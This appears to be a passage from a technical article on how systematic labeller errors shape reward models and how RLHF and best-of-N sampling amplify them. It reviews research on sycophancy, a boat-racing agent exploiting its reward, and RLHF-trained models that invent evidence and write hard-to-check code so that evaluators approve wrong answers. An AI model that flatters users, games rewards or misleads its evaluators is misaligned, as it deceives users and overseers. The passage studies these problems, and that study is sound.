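For category S, with δ = 0.1, the gap must be positive if the model's probabilities are off by less than 12.5 percentage points on average. The correctness-only model is off by 63 points on S, because it predicts that the wrong answer will win 17% of the time and the wrong answer actually wins 80% of the time. The theorem's guarantee does not cover an error that large, and the model's gap is negative. The bound therefore supports the same conclusion as the simpler example, that a reward model can avoid learning a systematic error only by predicting the labellers' choices badly on the questions where they make it.

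### Reward gaps in public reward models

To measure such gaps, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers from public tests, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and added a user's mistaken view. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can but aren't sure. In another, the user challenges a correct answer the model has already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

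The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged the model's answer than when the user suggested a wrong one. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so greater size did not solve the problem within that range. The experiment did not cover the much larger reward models that commercial developers often use.

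On most prompts, these reward models favoured the correction, so they had not learned a rule as crude as the two-feature formula, which would always favour the user's false belief. The positive gaps may not all come from a preference for agreement. The instruction to support the user may have changed the tone or length of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. They also had no human choices for the same prompts, so a positive gap could reflect either labellers' errors on similar questions or a feature the model learned elsewhere.

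Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. Labellers may find a supportive answer more pleasant even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest where the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, and independent labellers should reduce it. This prediction remains a conjecture, and independent labellers would help only with misconceptions peculiar to the user, because they are as likely as anyone else to hold a popular one.

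### The dispute over label noise

Neural networks can learn well from data in which most labels are wrong, but people disagree about whether this makes biased ratings less worrying. The usual evidence is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), an image-recognition study that took correctly labelled images and added many copies with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still recognised over 90% of new digits. About 11 in every 101 of those training labels were right, compared with the 10.1 expected by chance. On ImageNet, which has many more categories, a network trained with five random labels for every correct one still had the right answer among its top five guesses over 70% of the time.

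Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors biased towards particular wrong digits. They added 20 noisy labels for each correct one and varied how many fell on the most common wrong digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until that wrong digit was about as common as the correct one. Reaching 90% accuracy also took more correct labels as noise increased, from 2,000 with ten noisy labels for each to 10,000 with fifty.

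Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) explain part of this mathematically in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. They assume that all wrong labels are equally likely, and prove that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows if the chance of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten digits, the limit is 90%, because the errors are spread over nine wrong digits and, below that limit, each is less common than the right one. A preference comparison has only two possible outcomes, so the limit is 50%.

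Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues the contrary in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be fatal. He holds that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the most accurate model of their ratings will also predict the errors and give high scores to whatever causes them. He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

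*and all the shoggoths merely players*, a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, presents a debate between the two positions. Its optimist points out that neural networks can learn to recognise digits from mostly wrong labels, as long as the right label is slightly more common than any wrong one. The optimist then asks why biased human ratings would cause a catastrophe rather than a small loss of performance.

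On what the model learns, the noise experiments support Yudkowsky more than they count against him. Training succeeds in them when the right label stays the most common, which it does not in category S. Rolnick and colleagues also let the noise depend on the correct digit "but not on the image itself". Suppose 10% of sevens have a bar through them, and labellers always read these as fours. Then 90% of sevens carry the right label, but a network that can detect the bar will learn to call barred sevens fours. The right label has to be the most common one within every group of images that the network can distinguish, and high average label accuracy does not ensure this.

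Yudkowsky's description of regular, predictable errors includes many that occur less than half the time, and networks appear to tolerate those. The experiments suggest, for example, that mistaking sevens for fours 40% of the time would do little harm. But this tolerance partly reflects how researchers measure accuracy in image recognition, where only the network's top choice counts. Feedback training uses both the sign and the size of the reward gap. If labellers choose the wrong answer 40% of the time on some category, the gap is −0.41 instead of −2.20. The reward still favours the right answer, but it provides much less incentive to give it.

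The harder disagreement is about how closely real training approaches perfect learning. In the discussion below the dialogue, its author cites a distinction that the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2015 between two systems for labelling videos, one that predicts what label a person would give and one that uses a model of the world like the one in a person's head. If the video shows a text offering $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple, the first system might predict "apple", since a person might take the money. The dialogue's author thinks that which kind of system training produces is a complicated empirical question that arguments about perfect learning can't settle.

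The running example suggests that whether a reward model learns the labellers' error depends on how common the error is. The two kinds of system agree wherever labellers are right, so only labellers' mistakes favour the one that predicts people. With S at 10% of comparisons, learning the error lowers the average loss by 0.11. If S were one comparison in a thousand, the reduction would be about 0.001, and a model might never learn the error during a short training run. An error that follows a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, is easier to learn, because every comparison that fits the rule is evidence for it. Without such a rule, the model would have to learn the error case by case. The regularity that Yudkowsky describes therefore affects how fast a model learns an error, as well as whether the error survives averaging.

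### Why choices alone cannot reveal an error

No method can work out what labellers really wanted from their choices without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a study of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

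Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. They prove it in one line by imagining a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. More observation doesn't help identify the reward function, since the theorem holds even for an observer who already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They add that whatever policy a system then follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

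Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually deal with such ambiguity, fails here because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that a person wants nothing and acts as they do for no reason. Another is that they want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. A third is that they want the opposite of what they do and always fail to get it. Each is hardly more complicated than a plain description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of human wants and biases is much more complicated. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the realistic account also gives another explanation of about the same complexity.

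For category S, this argument means that several explanations fit the same labels. The labellers may want true answers but share some misconceptions. They may want answers that support the user, and judge accurately which ones do. Or they may care about truth on most topics but about politeness when someone has stated a belief. All three explanations predict that labellers will prefer the wrong answer 80% of the time on S and the right answer 90% of the time elsewhere, so no number of further comparisons of the same kind can show which is correct.

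The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people value more whatever they choose more often, and that only their inconsistency is error. Armstrong and Mindermann note that methods built on this assumption, which they call noisy rationality, go wrong when people repeat the same mistake. In the running example, the 80% preference on S counts under the formula as a real preference for the wrong answer.

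The theorem covers only what can be inferred from behaviour, but developers can also use what they already know. They can decide in advance that a false statement about the Great Wall is a mistake, whatever labellers choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such commitments normative assumptions, and point out that people must already share many of them because they often agree on when someone else is being irrational. A gold label applies one of these assumptions to a single comparison, and can show that most labellers were wrong there if somebody knows the right answer.

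## How optimisation enlarges the error on the affected questions

A reward model that favours wrong answers on category S does no harm until its scores are used to train a policy or, without any training, to select answers by best-of-N sampling. Both uses can produce wrong answers on S more often than the labellers chose them.

### The policy that training aims for

For a single question, the training objective (average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence) has an exact solution. Let π_base(y) be the base policy's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) the score of that answer. The solution is

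π*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, we can solve the equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, this gives

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base) = (1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term on the right. The KL divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

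Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same question:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × difference in score)

Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as doubling β. The values of β below are for scores on the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry formula.

Each question has its own Z. The full objective is an average over questions, and each term involves the answers to only one question. If training could set the answers to every question independently, a reward error on S would change only the answers on S. In practice, a neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so the error can also change answers to questions outside S.

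### The running example after training

The base policy answers 20% of the affected questions (the set S) wrongly, so the odds of a wrong answer start at 0.25. Wrong answers to these questions receive a reward ln 4 higher than correct ones, so the odds after training are 0.25 × 4^β, where β is the strength of optimisation. On other questions the odds also start at 0.25, but wrong answers receive a reward ln 9 lower than correct ones, so the odds after training are 0.25 × 9^(−β).

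| Optimisation strength β | Wrong answers on S | Wrong answers elsewhere | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.3% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.03% | 9.4% |

Each unit of β multiplies the policy's odds of a wrong answer on S by the labellers' odds of choosing the wrong answer. At β = 2, the policy is wrong on S exactly as often as the labellers were, and at higher β it is wrong more often. This happens because training favours the higher-scoring answer rather than reproducing the labellers' 80 to 20 split.

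The overall error rate falls to about 7.3% near β = 1.2, then climbs towards 10%. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this pattern, in which true performance first improves and later gets worse, as typical when training optimises an imperfect stand-in for the true goal. On S, the error grows from the start, but the overall average hides this because the other 90% of questions improve so much. Even at β = 3, a developer who tracked only the average would see that training had cut errors by more than half, although over 99% of the remaining errors would be on S.

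The KL penalty does not protect S more than other questions. At β = 2, the policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 0.83 on S and 0.21 elsewhere, so it has moved about four times as far on the questions where it got worse. The false reward gained from this movement outweighs the penalty for it.

The reward model that could not distinguish S from other questions matched fewer labels, but it would have produced a better policy here because it scored right answers higher on every question, with a gap of −1.59. At β = 2, the resulting policy is wrong on 1.0% of all questions, compared with 8.3% when the reward model can distinguish S.

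### Optimising harder to overcome noise

Stronger optimisation can make up for random errors. For example, if random flips shrink a gap from −2.94 to −1.21, making β about 2.4 times as large restores the original policy. On questions where most labels are wrong, the same increase in β makes the policy worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The gain in true reward over the base policy is then at most

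σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

This bound holds for perfect labels and for labels with Bradley-Terry noise. Once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of pM, further optimisation brings little benefit, but a developer who collects more comparisons can use a larger K.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller reward models on them. Their square-root-of-a-logarithm law fitted the results closely, with R² of 97% to 99%. But the same large model also supplied the "true" rewards, so its labels could not be systematically wrong by that standard. In category S, the reward model would learn the labellers' error more precisely from the extra data, and the larger K would let the policy act on that error.

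### Uncertainty and the upper tail

In the running example, all wrong answers to a question have the same score, and so do all right ones. Shapira and colleagues derive the change for scores of any kind. Let g be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Their Theorem 1 states that, for a given question,

error rate after training − error rate before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's answers, and it is positive when wrong answers tend to have larger weights exp(βr) than right ones. On S at β = 1, we can set the score of right answers to 0 and that of wrong answers to ln 4, which gives weights of 1 and 4. Then Z = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 and the covariance is 0.48. The share of wrong answers therefore rises by 0.48 / 1.6 = 0.30, from 20% to 50%.

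For a yes-or-no property like wrongness, the formula splits into parts that are easier to interpret:

change = p × (1 − p) × (m_wrong − m_right) / Z

Here p is the base policy's error rate on the question, and the two m terms are the average weights of wrong and right answers. The factor p × (1 − p) measures the base policy's uncertainty. It is largest when right and wrong answers are equally likely, and close to zero when the base policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that confidently knows the answer is effectively unaffected by the amplification.

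A base policy that is confident in the correct answers keeps the error small only if optimisation is weak enough. Suppose the base policy were wrong on just 1% of S. With the same reward gap, its error rate would be 3.9% at β = 1, 14% at β = 2 and 39% at β = 3. Starting at 1% rather than 20% means that β must be about 2.3 higher to reach the same error rate. Only a starting probability of exactly zero would prevent the error.

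As β grows, the average weights depend increasingly on the highest-scoring answers, because the exponential function magnifies large scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of change, and the following example is a variant of it. Suppose every right answer scores 1, while 95% of wrong answers score 0 and the other 5% are so persuasive that they score 2.5. Wrong answers then average only 0.125. Training reduces an initial error rate of 20% to 13% at β = 1, but the rate is 22% at β = 2 and 53% at β = 3, because the weight on the few persuasive wrong answers grows fastest.

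Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation, where exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr. The change is then approximately β × Cov(g, r), which for right and wrong answers equals

β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

This predicts a rise of 2.2 percentage points on S at β = 0.1, and the exact figure is 2.3. By the theorem, if the covariance between wrongness and reward is positive on average over a set of questions, the error rate on that set rises for every β up to some limit β₀, whose size the theorem does not give.

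### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N uses the scores only to rank answers. If all wrong answers on S have one score and all right answers have a lower one, the developer gets a right answer only when all N samples are right. The error rate on S is therefore

1 − 0.8^N

which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. On other questions, the selected answer is wrong only if every sample is wrong, which happens 0.2^N of the time, or 0.16% for N = 4. The overall error rate is lowest at N = 3, at 5.6%, and rises to 9.7% by N = 16.

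Best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers, so a tiny reward gap can raise the error rate as much as a large one. Suppose labellers were evenly split apart from the 3-point shift in the illustration from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. The wrong answer would then win 53% of comparisons, and the reward gap would be only 0.12. Training with β = 3 would raise the error rate from 20% to 26%, while best-of-16 would still raise it to 97%. Real scores vary among answers of the same kind, so a small gap would not separate right from wrong this cleanly, and best-of-N would have a weaker effect.

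Theorem 3 allows for such variation. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers to a question that score no higher than y. Then

error rate with best-of-N − base error rate = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U^(N−1) is the chance that none of the other N − 1 samples scores higher than y. For N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile of scores becomes about 14 times as probable as before, while an answer at the median becomes about 2,000 times less probable. How often the procedure returns a wrong answer therefore depends on how common wrong answers are near the top of the ranking. Unlike the formula for trained policies, this one describes the procedure exactly, as long as no two answers tie for the top score.

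Shapira and colleagues tested whether a measured reward gap predicts if optimisation will make a model agree with users more or less. They split the prompts they had already scored into those where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and those where correcting responses did. Then they applied best-of-N to a different language model, using the same reward model to choose the answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less often on prompts where correcting responses had.

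This is good evidence that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. It is weaker evidence about human error, because the same reward model defined the two groups and selected the answers. Shapira and colleagues also compared the second language model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and found the trained version more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. The gap was positive on only a minority of prompts, so counting prompts would not have predicted an overall increase. The increases may have been larger than the decreases, or the reward used in that model's training may have favoured agreement more often than the public reward models did.

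### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The formula for the optimal policy describes where training would end, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse what happens on the way. They study policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, in which each answer has an internal score, or logit, that determines its probability. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, the logit of an answer grows at a rate of

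probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training quickly makes an answer more likely only if the answer scores above average and the policy already gives it fairly often. Shang and colleagues use this condition to sort reward errors by their effect on true reward.

| Effect | Reward error | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad answer scores higher than the best answer | None | The policy can move to the bad answer |
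| Harmful | A bad answer gets a middling score | The score is above the initial average but below the best answer's, and the bad answer starts out more common than the best one | Training can stall at the bad answer |
| Benign | An answer gets an incorrect score below the initial average | It is not the best answer | The answer generally gains no probability |
| Benign | A rare answer gets an incorrect score | Its initial probability is low enough for the length of training | Training proceeds almost as if the score were correct |
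| Beneficial | A mediocre answer gets a low score | It starts out more common than the best answer | Training can reach the best answer sooner |

An example explains the surprising result in the last row. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The logit of the mediocre answer grows about 17 times as fast as that of the best one, because the policy produces the mediocre answer 20 times as often. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best answer's reward is then only 0.2 above the average, so the policy learns it slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Scoring the mediocre answer as a bad one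 avoids the delay.

They found a similar effect when they trained a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier at the outset, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could get it to learn both.

The error on category S is the first harmful kind, because wrong answers there score higher than right ones and are common from the start. Without a KL penalty, optimisation would eventually drive the error rate on S towards 100%, however small the gap in score.

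Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare wrong answers applies to a fixed training time, and the longer the training, the rarer the answers must be for it to hold. This explains the apparent conflict with the optimal-policy formula, under which a 1% error rate grew to 39% at β = 3. Rare errors take longer to grow. With one right and one wrong answer and no KL penalty, Shang and colleagues' equations imply that the error rate takes about 17 times as long to reach 50% from 1% as from 20%. A short run may therefore end before it amplifies an error that a long run would amplify.

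The proofs assume a single question, a simplified policy with fixed features for each answer, and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. To test the theory in practice, Shang and colleagues trained four language models, each against 13 reward models, and adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore misrankings that the theory treats as unlikely to do harm. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain from training better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 in the main experiments and was negative in some settings. Knowing which errors are harmful in theory is therefore of only limited help in choosing a reward model.

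### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers can check a reward model on answers from the base policy, and a small average error there looks reassuring. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give an example in which it is misleading. The base policy gives bad answers with a small probability ε. Good answers have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the reward model scores good answers 0 and bad ones γ, a positive number. The mean squared error of the scores is ε × (1 + γ)², which is tiny when ε is. After training, however, the odds of a bad answer are

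ε / (1 − ε) × exp(βγ)

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the mean squared error is 0.004, yet the policy gives bad answers half the time at β = 6.9 and 96% of the time at β = 10.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage. They measure regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the one that training on the true reward would produce. Both policies are judged by true reward minus the KL penalty. The regret is at most

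(β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error

Here the variance is measured on the answers the developer checked. The coverage factor compares an answer's probability under a policy with its probability among those checked answers. It is the largest ratio of the first to the second for any answer, under the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy on the path between them. If training makes some answer a thousand times more common than it was among the checked answers, the factor is at least a thousand, and a small measured error guarantees very little.

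Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that no clever way of using the scores removes this problem entirely. They assume that the developer can sample from the base policy and knows only that the reward model's mean squared error on those samples is at most ε². The aim is to match some better policy. Their coverage measure C is the average, over the better policy's answers, of how many times more probable each answer is than under the base policy. For any method, there is some true reward and some reward model for which the shortfall in true reward is at least

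¼ × √(C × ε²)

If the better policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. A mean squared error of 0.01 then allows a shortfall of at least 0.25, on a scale where true rewards start at 0 and may go no higher than 1. This is a worst case, so an actual reward model may do much better.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues' upper bound on the shortfall has two parts. The first shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second is proportional to √(N × ε²), because selection can make a badly misjudged answer up to N times as common. They prove that the shortfall does grow this way in some cases. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with a public reward model first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N increased.

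A KL penalty does not always limit the damage either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large values are common enough, some policies score arbitrarily well on the penalised objective while their true utility stays close to the base policy's. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, strong optimisation raises true utility. Category S does not meet the independence condition, because its error depends on whether the answer is right.

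A reward error on a rare category of questions can do only limited damage overall, as long as the answers to different questions are independent. S makes up 10% of questions, so it can add at most 10 percentage points to the overall error rate. A reward error on rare answers has no such limit, because the policy can learn to give those answers to every question.

This limit depends on the policy having no influence over which questions it gets. An agent that acts over many steps has some influence over the situations it faces, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies such agents. The agent moves between states and observes a reward in each, but in some states a faulty sensor, a software bug or a supervisor's misjudgement makes the observed reward differ from the true one. The paper cites an agent that was trained on a boat-racing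 game and circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.

Everitt and colleagues' first result, Theorem 11, allows any true reward and any pattern of corruption. Regret here is the true reward the agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in. Whatever the agent does, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption makes the observed rewards identical. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it acts the same way in both, and doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since observations in such a general setting carry no information about true reward.

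Theorem 16 is more troubling because it assumes far more favourable conditions. Only a few states are corrupt (two are enough for the proof), the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the potentially corrupt states have a true reward of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet an agent that maximises observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of potentially corrupt states. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent settles in the state with the highest observed reward, and in the worst case that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward. An agent that allows for corruption and tries to infer the true rewards can do just as badly, because its observations don't show which states are corrupt.

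Everitt and colleagues argue that in cases like the boat race, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers. An error that inflates a state's reward also gives the agent a reason to seek out that state. The agent would usually fare much better if the corruption fell on two randomly chosen states.

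## What training on real human judgements has produced

The calculations so far assume an error rate. Researchers who study real judgements have to find the error first, then show that it, rather than something else in training, changed the model. Most of their evidence concerns sycophancy, which resembles category S when the user is wrong.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five AI assistants of the time in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, LLaMA 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

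To find out whether human preferences encourage this, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the human choice:

P(a beats b) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response a has more of the feature, −1 if response b does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that the regression gives to that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

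No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A 6-point advantage moves an even choice to 56%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. If nothing else separated the answers, that gap would raise a 20% error rate to 29% at β = 2, according to the formula for the optimal policy.

A preference for agreement isn't necessarily an error, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response endorsed it. They used the grader on HH-RLHF, on votes by visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena, and on Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which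 the preferred response endorsed the claim more strongly than the other response, minus the share in which it endorsed the claim less strongly.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
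| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is strong when a factual claim is valid and weak when a moral claim is invalid, so part of the preference that Sharma and colleagues measured was probably justified. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most on invalid moral claims. These voters had written the prompts themselves, which fits the suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the same person asks and judges. The comparison can't confirm this, because the three datasets differ in their questions, responses and instructions.

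### What optimisation did to agreement

Sharma and colleagues also tested false beliefs alone, using 266 misconceptions. For each one, they had a model write 4,096 persuasive responses endorsing it and kept the best. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose between the endorsement and a correction that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging someone else's beliefs and still sometimes chose the endorsement, so using independent judges reduces the problem at most.

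The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a response endorsing a misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. As the number of samples in best-of-N sampling rose from 1 to 32, the selected responses less often agreed with users' suggested answers or repeated their mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and tailored its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it. Sycophancy was already present when this stage began, so earlier training had contributed too.

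In the best-controlled comparison, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 responses per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then used different scorers to select the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses selected using Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic. An ideal scorer that always ranks truthful responses above sycophantic ones would have reduced this to about 25%. The responses came from the same model in both cases, so the difference comes from the scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human error, because the reward model was also trained on AI judgements and may have generalised badly from correct labels.

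### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite unwarranted agreement, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer releases have since replaced. Models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it.

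Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The models were not trained further between the two measurements, so the profile caused the increase, although earlier training may have made them sensitive to such profiles.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people still reward agreement. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions over several turns. Its accuracy was 59.6% without special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy first and 8.7% when told to agree at almost any cost. About 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly agreeable one, to discuss policy or get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated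 the two agreeable versions no higher than the ordinary one. Because they were not judging the answers to the factual questions, their ratings show which manner they preferred and cannot count as wrong labels.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, to find the stage at which sycophancy appears. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even models with no post-training moved towards it, so labellers can't have caused the shift in those models. A professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable person's. When the user objected to an answer, models without post-training mostly kept it, while every post-trained checkpoint gave it up more often.

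To make this comparison fair, Yao and colleagues grouped questions by how firmly the model held its answer, measured as the log-odds of that answer against a wrong alternative. A claim changes the answer only if it moves these log-odds by more than the initial lead, so a model can change its answer less often just because it started out more confident.

Some of the checkpoints that gave in had been fine-tuned only on example responses, before any training on preference labels. Preference labels therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the examples could also reflect people's or other models' preference for agreement. Studies disagree about the effect of preference training. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which giving in increased mainly at the preference stage, and a 2022 study in which RLHF neither increased nor decreased agreement with users' opinions.

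Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled test of the judge's influence, using GRPO to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on an AI judge's scores. For each of 20 values, such as empathy, they trained one copy with a rubric that rewarded the value and another with a rubric that rewarded its opposite. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 10 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and the copy trained to show the value had the higher rate for all 20 values.

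Only the rubric differed within each pair, so the judge's standard caused the difference. However, the researchers had picked values that were likely to favour agreement. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether training a model on human feedback makes people worse at spotting its wrong answers. The models had about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards, and the result may not carry over to newer models.

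One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against either a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments or a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems in which a program counts as correct only if it passes every official test.

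People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
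|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong outputs on the same questions. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

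The programmers had not become careless, since they spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540). Wen and colleagues found that the trained QuALITY model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained APPS model wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. In one case, its program passed fewer of the official tests than the untrained model's program (26.8% compared with 58.3%), but its flaw was harder to find.

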